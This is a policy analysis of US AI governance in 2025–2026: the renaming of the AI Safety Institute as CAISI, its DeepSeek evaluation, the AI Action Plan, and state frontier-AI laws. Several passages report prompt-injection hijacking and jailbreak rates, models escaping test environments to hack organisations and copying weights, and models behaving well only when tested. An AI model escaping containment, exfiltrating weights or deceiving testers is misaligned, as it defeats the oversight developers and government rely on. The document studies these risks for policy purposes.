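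In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) paid more attention to the qualifications, mentioning both the concession on safety and the warning about incumbents. Hodges, who worked on technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought Vance was offering the big technology companies a choice between aligning with American values and inviting "judgment". On this view, the government does not simply leave companies alone, and a lab that halted might have to justify the decision.

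European leaders argued that regulation helps people trust AI and therefore use it. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," Macron said. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI "has to be safe", but also promised to cut red tape. (The headline on Adamson and Madhani's report reads as if Vance had said her line about red tape.) Vance left after his own speech, so he was not in the hall for either reply.

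Safety advocates directed most of their criticism at the summit as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was vague and unambitious. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS explained the disappointment by noting that frontier models had become much more capable since Bletchley, and the risks had grown with them. Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rumours had already spread in Paris that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name too.

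## The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the rumours in Paris by announcing that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The centre stayed inside NIST and, like AISI, had no power over developers. It kept testing American models for much the same dangers and took on the job of examining foreign ones. By late 2026 it was advising labs on what to do when a model acts outside its instructions, though it had little money and no permanent director.

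### From January to June 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, left in early February 2025, and the administration kept the institute out of the Paris summit a few days later. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to the companies, universities and nonprofits in AISI's research consortium. The earlier terms had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills members should bring. The new terms omitted all three and made reducing "ideological bias", a phrase that also appears in Order 14179, a priority for members.

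Fairness was an obvious target for an administration that objected to Biden's equity policies, but safety was less so because much of AISI's safety work concerned weapons and hacking. The institute's draft guidance for developers on managing misuse, which NIST published, has one appendix on chemical and biological risks and another on cyber risks.

Officials were still changing the agency's new name in the last week of May. On 27 May Lutnick told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned name kept the word "safety" and that an early draft of a press release listed largely the same responsibilities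 as before. The name announced on 3 June dropped the word. A name settled so late is weak evidence of what officials wanted the agency to do, and its list of tasks is better evidence.

### The old remit and the new one

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". AISI had never limited anyone, because its work with developers was voluntary. Lutnick then promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards", so he kept national security as the main reason for testing them.

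The department gave CAISI six tasks, which are compared below with what AISI had been doing.

| Function | AISI | CAISI from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Draft guidance on managing misuse | Guidelines on measuring and improving security; help with voluntary standards | Kept, with more stress on security |
| Tests of American models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements; unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
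| Foreign models | No separate task | Tests for abilities, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence; studies of who uses the models | Added |
| International competition | No separate task | Assessments of the state of the competition | Added |
| Work with other agencies | A taskforce that included Defense, Energy and Homeland Security | Joint methods and tests with the same departments and others | Kept |
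| Work abroad | Joint testing with Britain; a network of national safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; ensuring US dominance of standards | New purpose |
| Contact with industry | Testing and research, while another Commerce bureau collected developers' reports | Industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and research | Larger role |

Lutnick's department named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks. Biden's order had also covered weapons and hacking, but its third example, a model that evades human control through deception, has no counterpart on the 2025 list. The list begins with "such as", so CAISI was free to study other dangers. Of its six tasks, the closest to addressing loss of control is a search for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", which applies only to adversaries'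 systems, such as Chinese models. CAISI had no explicit instruction to look for hidden behaviour in American models.

The word "demonstrable" also favoured dangers that were easier to show in a test. A tester can show that a model writes working attack code by having it write some. In mid-2025 it was much harder to show that a model would escape its developer's control outside a contrived experiment.

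The centre was renamed again in autumn 2026, after Trump began a campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes the Homeland Security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a telecommunications failure that grounded every flight in the country. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". This second renaming changed only the name, and "CAISI" here refers to the centre under either name.

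### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first large comparison of foreign and American models in autumn 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to GovConExec, it used 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests, in areas from software engineering to cybersecurity. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The main figures were as follows:

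- **Performance.** The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Hijacking.** R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert it from its task. Hijacked agents sent simulated phishing messages, ran malware and stole data.
- **Jailbreaking.** When testers used tricks to get around the models' refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
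- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.
- **Cost.** One American model was 35 percent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best, at similar performance.

The hijacking, jailbreaking and cost figures are from BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

The jailbreaking result is the strongest of these, because a gap of 86 percentage points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone. The cost result is much weaker because it rests on one favourable pairing, yet Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* presented it as a general finding that DeepSeek's models were costlier. The 20 percent performance figure is also easy to misread as a gap of 20 percentage points. If DeepSeek's model solved 50 tasks out of 100, 20 percent more would be 60, whereas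 a gap of 20 percentage points would be 70. A test built around one party's propaganda can't show whether American models have their own political slants.

CAISI also had an interest in the result, because its assigned tasks included both evaluating foreign models and ensuring American dominance of standards. Lutnick credited Trump's AI Action Plan with making the evaluation possible and said the findings showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's interest is a reason to want another laboratory to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, so customers did not seem to share Lutnick's concern about foreign AI.

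CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June. Both developers published their models' weights, so anyone can test them without permission. To test a closed American model, CAISI depends on the company's cooperation.

### Agreements and tests at home

The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with AISI in 2024 stayed in effect after it was renamed CAISI. CAISI has tested their models for dangerous abilities, including offensive hacking and help with weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. CAISI has also run a joint exercise with the British institute.

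CAISI also has several newer agreements with other kinds of partners. NIST lists one with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. Under it, CAISI helps evaluate models for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. Another is a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyse private data without copying it. Such methods might one day let CAISI examine a lab's records without the records leaving the lab's machines.

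A third agreement, with the testing company Scale AI, dates from February 2025 and produced its first benchmark in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Experts curated the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale kept them secret so that developers could not train models on them.

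Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. Models answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem measures what information a model has and whether it will provide it. To measure how much a model helps novices, which researchers call "uplift", testers would also need to compare novices with and without access to the model. On 24 November 2026, CAISI published draft practices for measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on the draft by 22 February 2027.

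### Money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* gives the same figure for AISI's initial budget, although the models and the list of tasks have both grown since. At the sales rate Kahn reported in August 2026, Anthropic took in $10 million in less than an hour and a half.

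CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired them within days. Chris Fall, the replacement, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), but had not done so by early November. ABC News calls the centre "tiny" and says it has lost staff, without giving a number.

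In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee vote is an early step, and an authorisation permits spending without providing any money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. On Vance's theory, OpenAI is an incumbent asking for a stronger government tester, though one with no power to keep a rival's product off the market.

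### Whether only the name changed

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the renaming as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". Carvao (2025) saw a shift away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

MacKenzie's reading fits CAISI's work with American labs well, since the centre kept the voluntary agreements and went on testing for biological, chemical and hacking dangers. The reading fits the rest of the record less well. Unlike CAISI, AISI had no instruction to resist foreign regulation, and CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai serve a contest with China that was not part of AISI's stated purpose. Carvao was right about these priorities, but anyone who concluded in mid-2025 that the government no longer cared about loss of control would have been wrong by October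 2026.

Over the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of their testing environments and hacked real organisations. Loss of control had become demonstrable. On 16 October CAISI published advice on such events with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" by three features:

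1. One or more AI agents take significant actions.
2. Neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agents to take them.
3. The actions compromise rules or safeguards that the operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge.

An event can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The agencies also define a near-miss as a case in which no incident happened but one was reasonably foreseeable or imminent. They exclude actions that result from planted instructions, so the hijackings in the DeepSeek evaluation, a form of misuse, would not qualify.

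The agencies also took the danger seriously in their detailed advice. They advise labs to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in their surroundings, and to pay particular attention to channels an agent could use to copy a model's weights. They also warn against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor a model under test, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). In a press release, NSA (2026) said control incidents could occur at any stage of development, testing or deployment.

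This interest probably had other causes besides the summer's break-ins. NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants, on 14 May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the resulting report covers harms from "unintended actions" as well as from misuse and attacks.

All of this treats loss of control as a security problem, in which an agent does something it should not and the lab contains it. A model that behaved well because it noticed it was being tested would cause no incident to report. The six tasks still do not mention loss of control in American models, so a new director could drop the subject without revising them.

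### What CAISI could do if a developer halted

The October guidance treats some halts as ordinary good practice. The agencies advise labs to have policies for shutting down a model or test, and to strengthen containment before letting agents resume. They also want executives who know the risks to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. If a lab stopped a training run because its model had tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, it could point out that it was following the advice of three federal agencies, including the NSA. The advice concerns incidents, so it would be a weaker defense for a lab that stopped because it feared what its next model might do.

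CAISI would have to rely on the lab to tell it why it had halted. "Notify Government" is one of the ten practices, but all ten are voluntary. A lab that already works with CAISI can tell it in confidence, and might well do so after a break-in that the police or the victim would discover anyway. A lab that halted because its model was disappointing would have no incident to report. CAISI could infer little from that lab's silence, since a lab with a real incident could lawfully stay silent too.

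CAISI could most easily check a lab's reason for halting if the lab had withheld a finished model because of its skill at hacking or chemistry. CAISI could then run its own tests, provided the lab gave it access. An attempted escape is harder to verify, because the same model might not try again in a different environment. CAISI would need the lab's logs and details of its safeguards. The guidance advises labs to retain evidence and work with independent auditors, but CAISI cannot demand any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. CAISI's tests are a partial exception, because the government designs them, though the company must agree to them.

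Even an imperfect check would be worth having. In the earlier invented example, a costly halt raised an official's estimate that a danger was real from 20 to 56 percent. Suppose CAISI's test detects a real danger 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. If it finds the danger, the odds rise from 5 to 4 to

$$\frac{5}{4} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} = 10$$

or about 91 percent. If it finds nothing, they fall to

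$$\frac{5}{4} \times \frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 0.28$$

or about 22 percent, roughly where the official began. The result could therefore make a large difference to whether officials believed the lab.

CAISI was in a poor position to publicly confirm a company's halt in late 2026. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. (ABC News says the centre had stopped publishing its research, but it still published the October guidance and the November draft.) Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried, that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

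Some people thought this arrangement could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A finding that a leading American model was too dangerous to continue training would be awkward for officials committed to dominance, who could now see it before the public did. CAISI might still persuade them in private that a lab had halted for good reason, but the public would probably have to rely on what the lab and the White House chose to say.

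## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline in Order 14179, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan is the fullest official account of the dominance policy. It includes most of the tasks that Lutnick had given CAISI seven weeks earlier, and some research that people worried about safety had wanted, on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also describes AI development as a race that the country must win, and it contains no instructions on what officials should do if an American company stops or slows down.

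### How the White House wrote it

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas in February 2025 and accepted them until 15 March, according to Just Security. TechTarget reported more than 8,700 submissions shortly after the deadline, and Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) later put the number at over 10,000. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser.

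Anthropic (2025) sent its submission on 6 March and "strongly" supported the effort to strengthen American "dominance and leadership" in AI. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that the company made six recommendations, led by tighter export controls on chips and government oversight of national security tests on models. Anthropic thought there was little time because it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

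OpenAI (2025) wrote a week later, with Trump's sentence about dominance at the top of its letter. It asked for relief from state AI laws, arguing that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome ones. It also wanted to keep training models on copyrighted material. TechTarget reported that Google asked for outright preemption of state rules on frontier models.

Anthropic and OpenAI each got some of what they wanted from the plan. It has a good deal on testing and export controls, and it threatens the funding of states with burdensome AI laws, but it stops short of preemption and doesn't mention copyright. Both companies had made their requests in the administration's own vocabulary. This is normal lobbying, but a company that has told the White House how much it wants American dominance can expect officials to quote its letter back if it later stops training.

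### The three pillars

The plan binds nobody by itself. It is a list of "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies, and CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* stresses that its proposals are "just that". GovCIO's *One Year Later* counts more than 90 actions. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103. (One of them, on building security tests for AI, appears twice in identical words.)

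The plan groups its actions under three pillars. The first, innovation, is largely about removing rules and getting people to use AI. Here the White House complains that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a charge that is milder than the one in its January fact sheet and fits the evidence better. The second pillar is about building data centres, power supplies and chip factories. The third is about selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from adversaries and testing models for security risks.

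The table gives some of the largest actions outside the safety provisions, with their status on 27 August 2026 according to the Wilson Center.

| Pillar | Action | Who leads | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI | OSTP and the budget office | OSTP asked the public for examples in September 2025 |
| Innovation | Help start-ups and academics rent computing power through a better financial market | NIST, OSTP and the National Science Foundation | A federal programme has given computing to over 600 research teams; no federal market exists |
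| Infrastructure | Speed up environmental permits for data centres | Several agencies | Two projects have entered a fast-track process |
| Infrastructure | Open federal land to data centres | Agencies with large holdings | The Department of Energy has selected four sites |
| Infrastructure | Strengthen the electricity grid | No single agency | The Department of Energy has offered about $1.9 billion for upgrades |
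| Diplomacy and security | Export packages of American chips, models and applications | Commerce | 78 applications; no priority packages named |
| Diplomacy and security | Control exports of more parts for chip-making machines | Commerce | No major revision of the Biden-era controls |

The Wilson Center found that the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and started work on nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. Its standard for completion was lenient, since it counted a recommendation as complete once an agency had issued the relevant document or launched the relevant programme. It found no completed data centres or delivered megawatts attributable to the plan, and blamed this mainly on how hard it has become to build anything large in America.

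### The three orders signed with the plan

Trump launched the plan at a summit in Washington and signed three executive orders there. Unlike the plan, these give agencies instructions.

Order 14318 directs agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the power plants that serve them, and to make federal land available. Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to buy only language models that give truthful answers and don't favour an ideology. Order 14320 sets up the export programme in the table, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of American AI for foreign buyers. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* summarises all three.

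None of the orders deals with a developer that stops training or withholds a model. Order 14319 affects frontier developers only when they sell to the government. The export order could, however, cause abroad the conflict that the April 2025 purchasing memo could cause at home, if a developer wanted to withdraw a model that an allied government relied on. (The order does not discuss this case.)

### The safety provisions

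The plan's safety provisions are more substantial than its title suggests. The White House admits that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that the most powerful ones may soon pose new national security risks. It also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, but doesn't ask for other changes. The administration evidently objected to the framework's politics more than to its approach to safety.

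The plan names no sum of money for any action, so each provision depends on an agency's existing budget or on Congress.

| Provision | Who leads | Whom it would bind | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Nobody | Programme launched in June 2026 |
| Tests of frontier models for security risks | CAISI | Nobody; developers take part by choice | Tests under way |
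| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | No agency named for the main requirement | Institutions with federal research money | An older framework applies; no new enforcement found |
| Response to AI incidents | NIST, with changes to CISA's playbooks | Federal agencies | Voluntary guidance for labs in October 2026 |
| Access to computing in an emergency | Department of Defense | Companies that sign an agreement | The Wilson Center reports no agreement |

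In testimony to the House Science Committee in January 2026, Kratsios summarized the plan as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. The provisions above fall outside those priorities, which may help explain their uneven progress.

#### Interpretability and control

The White House wanted DARPA to run a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model and why it produces a particular output. Control research looks for ways to keep a model within set limits, including future models more capable than today's. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under attack.

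The Plan's stated reason for funding this research is that the armed forces will find a model hard to use where lives are at stake if nobody can predict what it will do. That is a good reason, but the same ignorance could also justify holding a model back until the research has caught up. The White House treats poor understanding as an obstacle to using AI, but doesn't consider whether it should also be an obstacle to building more powerful AI.

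A budget memo of September 2025 listed the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI among the government's research priorities, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier companies in January 2026 (DARPA, 2026) and launched the AI Forge programme on 1 June. Universities lead the projects, and a nonprofit runs the forum that selects and manages them. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to the programme's first call. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* puts each project at $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to a year.

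In August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* still listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so the programme had apparently not started any research. AEI, a conservative think tank, had complained that the plan's measures on interpretability were modest and lacked "the urgency and scale this issue demands". The delay supports that complaint, although new federal research programmes always take time to start.

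The programme's research is closer to safety researchers' concerns than its military purpose implies. NSF says the work on control should lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The second round of research challenges, set out in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, includes controlling AI systems that do research and development on their own. CAISI's six tasks do not mention loss of control in American models, and AI Forge fills part of that gap, at least in its stated aims.

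#### Tests of frontier models

The plan gives CAISI the job of evaluating frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers" for risks such as hacking and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI was already doing this under its voluntary agreements. It has since published several evaluations of Chinese models, including a preliminary one with its British counterpart of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how other agencies use the results.

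The plan also does not say what should happen if an American model does alarmingly well on such a test. It justifies testing by arguing that America leads in AI, so the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. On this reasoning, the government tests an American model mainly to prepare for the next Chinese model, and only incidentally to help decide whether the American model is fit to release.

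The plan gives officials a better reason to accept a delayed release than a cancelled training run. A lab that finishes a model and withholds it can still let CAISI examine it, giving the government an early look at any dangerous abilities. A lab that stops a training run leaves nothing new to examine, and if a Chinese developer carries on, officials may first encounter the dangerous ability in an adversary's model. A lab worried about loss of control might see more reason to cancel the run, because a model that can escape is dangerous as soon as it exists.

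The White House has also become more involved in the testing. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre, and by October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes both facts to the news site The Information.

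#### Biosecurity

To make a dangerous virus from an AI-supplied design, a person would normally need to order synthetic DNA. Suppliers can screen those orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that do both, and would enforce this instead of "relying on voluntary attestation". It also calls for suppliers to share data, so that a customer refused by one cannot simply go to another. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* goes through these provisions one by one.

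The DNA requirement comes closest of all the safety provisions to a binding rule for people outside government. The Wilson Center found little progress on it. A 2024 screening framework still applied to federally funded research, but it relies on suppliers attesting that they comply, the weakness the plan was meant to fix. The center found no government-wide replacement with stronger enforcement and no data-sharing mechanism, though it acknowledged that some of the work may be secret.

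Better screening of DNA orders would also reduce the need for halts. A lab that fears its model could help someone design a pathogen has less reason to withhold the model if that person cannot buy the DNA. While screening remains patchy, preventing an attack depends more on the developer's decision about release.

#### Incidents and emergencies

The plan's passage on incident response is about keeping services running "if systems fail". It recommends that NIST and CAISI work with industry on standards for response teams, and that CISA, the cybersecurity agency, add AI to its playbooks for handling attacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead a new centre for sharing information about AI security threats. The Wilson Center's review mentions neither the new centre nor the playbooks. The three agencies' guidance of October 2026, which includes advice on when to shut down a model or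 a test, goes well beyond the plan's recommendations. It is more likely a response to that summer's break-ins than to a year-old recommendation.

The plan's one-sentence provision on emergencies directs the Department of Defense to seek agreements with cloud companies and other owners of computing infrastructure that would give it priority access in a national emergency. Trump could already use the Defense Production Act to put government orders first, so an agreement would mostly settle the details in advance. The agreements would cover only computing infrastructure. If a lab stopped a training run during a war, the Pentagon might claim the idle computers, but this provision would not let it order the lab to resume or to hand over the model's weights. A later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told agencies to speed up their access to advanced models and draw up a roadmap for high-security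 computing, according to the Wilson Center.

### What the plan has on stopping

The plan does not contain the words "pause", "halt" or "withhold". It uses "slow" only to describe things the government should speed up, such as hospitals' adoption of AI and the construction of chip factories, and "safety" only in the phrase "safety-critical". The plan does not call on developers to stop under any conditions, nor does it forbid or penalise stopping. It does not instruct officials to find out about a halt, verify the reason for it or respond to it.

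The AI Action Plan comes closest to a rule on voluntary halts in its passage on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It says in one sentence that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. A lab that withholds a finished model could fairly quote the first half, but the sentence is about the choice between open and closed release and doesn't cover the decision to stop training.

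The AI Action Plan also says the government should work with industry to weigh the spread of advanced AI against national security, and should help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. This supports a developer that stops because it cannot protect its weights, a case for which Vance also left room in Paris. The plan's introduction promises to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which is broad enough to include a model that deceives its testers, though no action in the plan deals specifically with such a model.

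The plan encourages open models, and the more it succeeds, the less a developer can achieve by stopping after release. A company that runs a closed model on its own machines can switch it off the day it discovers a danger. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies on other people's computers, though it can still decline to train a successor.

The government has not always left release up to the developer. The Wilson Center reports that in June 2026 the government temporarily used an export control to limit foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, after Anthropic's partners had found ways around the model's safeguards. Officials who hold the dominance policy are evidently willing to limit access to a frontier model temporarily. But here they made the decision themselves, the restriction applied to foreigners, and nobody had to stop training.

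### A race without a finishing line

Order 14179 left "dominance" undefined, and the plan comes closer to defining it. Its first paragraph argues that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This ecosystem includes chips, data centres, models, applications and the foreign customers who use them. The White House also wants America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and allies to build on American technology.

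The plan attaches no number to any of this, and "largest" is as open to interpretation as "dominance." It does direct CAISI to assess American and foreign systems and the state of the competition, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare how far rival governments have adopted AI. But it sets no target for the results and no deadline.

Sacks compared the plan to President Kennedy's declaration of the space race, as Bailey (2025) recalls in *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, and the plan itself promises to win "just like we won the space race". The comparison is poor in that Kennedy set a goal with a clear end, to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the end of the decade, and everyone could see that NASA had met it in July 1969. The plan has no such end point, because Trump's opening quotation calls for the country to "achieve and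 maintain" unchallenged technological dominance, and maintaining it is an ongoing task.

The lack of a target for the US lead over China makes any halt harder to defend, because every lost week counts against the lab, however long the lead. If the White House had decided that a 12-month lead was enough, and the actual lead was 14 months, a sympathetic official could point out that a halt that shortened the lead by one month would still leave the country above the target.

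A halt is easier to reconcile with the plan's definition of winning than with its slogan. If winning means having the largest ecosystem, one lab that stops for a month hardly affects the result, because the chip makers, data centres and other labs carry on. The White House also thinks the bottleneck in 2025 was "not necessarily the availability of models, tools, or applications" but how slowly organisations adopted them. If hospitals haven't worked out what to do with the present model, they lose little by waiting a few weeks for the next. This argument is weaker for abilities such as hacking, which a rival could use against the United States as soon as it had them.

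Officials at the launch spoke as if there were no room for such distinctions. Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump said that America was in a fast-paced competition "whether we like it or not". If that is true, a company that halts has simply fallen behind, whatever its reasons.

CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, agreed that America should protect its lead but saw a tension in calling publicly for "dominance". The word might be unhelpful for the plan's third pillar, under which the United States invites other countries into an alliance built on American technology, because those countries may wonder what their place would be if America is dominant.

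### Defenders and critics

Several people who worry about AI risk liked the plan more than one might expect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* praised "forward-thinking policies that increase oversight and mitigate risks", especially the research on interpretability and control. The group was less happy about the threat to state funding and the demand for "objective" language models, which it thought would make a fairly bipartisan subject partisan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the stronger safety testing but said that strict export controls and transparency standards for developers were still needed.

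OpenAI told OSTP in October 2025 that it was pleased the plan recognised how much the American lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* approved of the plan's support for factories and science, arguing that if a country is good at software but bad at building things, China might reap the physical benefits of its inventions.

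Free-market critics thought the plan relied too much on government. National Taxpayers Union's *The New US AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity* warned that subsidies and public-private partnerships could waste money and favour politically connected industries. It also criticised the plan for referring often to "global AI dominance" while making too few concrete recommendations. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* said it was unclear how agencies would carry out many of the recommendations, and the Wilson Center's 33 unverifiable items suggest that this was still a problem a year later.

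Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), an opinion piece, made the more basic objection that the plan ignored artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything. It argued that such systems would be even harder to understand than current ones. The omission is odd in a document about a race, because developers describe such systems as the goal of that race. It also left officials unprepared, because considering AI much more capable than the models of 2025 would have required them to ask whether the country might ever want to build it more slowly.

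By its first anniversary, the plan had started to look dated. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, security response tests AI Action Plan* that its emphasis on national security had proved prescient, because models had become much better at hacking and acting on their own. But they found that the White House's response to the resulting security problems had "veered" from the plan, and that companies no longer knew what to expect.

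## The campaign to override state AI laws

After Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty, state law became the main source of binding rules for frontier developers in the United States. California, New York and Illinois each passed a law aimed at the largest developers, and California's can turn a company's promise to halt into a legal obligation. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the White House and members of Congress tried several times to override state AI laws. By December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding them, and the main frontier AI bills it was considering would have left stronger state laws in place.

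### What the state laws require of a frontier developer

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. These duties apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

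SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The company must describe how it identifies catastrophic abilities and how it reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses one extensively in-house. The law does not require a condition for stopping, but if a company's framework includes one, ignoring it breaks state law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Nobody could have fined Anthropic for breaking its 2023 promise to pause training if its safety work fell behind, but California can fine a large developer that breaks the same promise in an SB 53 framework.

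The obligation is weaker than it sounds. A company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. A lab about to break one of its own commitments could therefore weaken the commitment first and explain afterwards. The fine is also tiny compared with the revenue of a company like Anthropic. Because the law punishes broken promises, a company's lawyers also have a reason to keep those promises vague.

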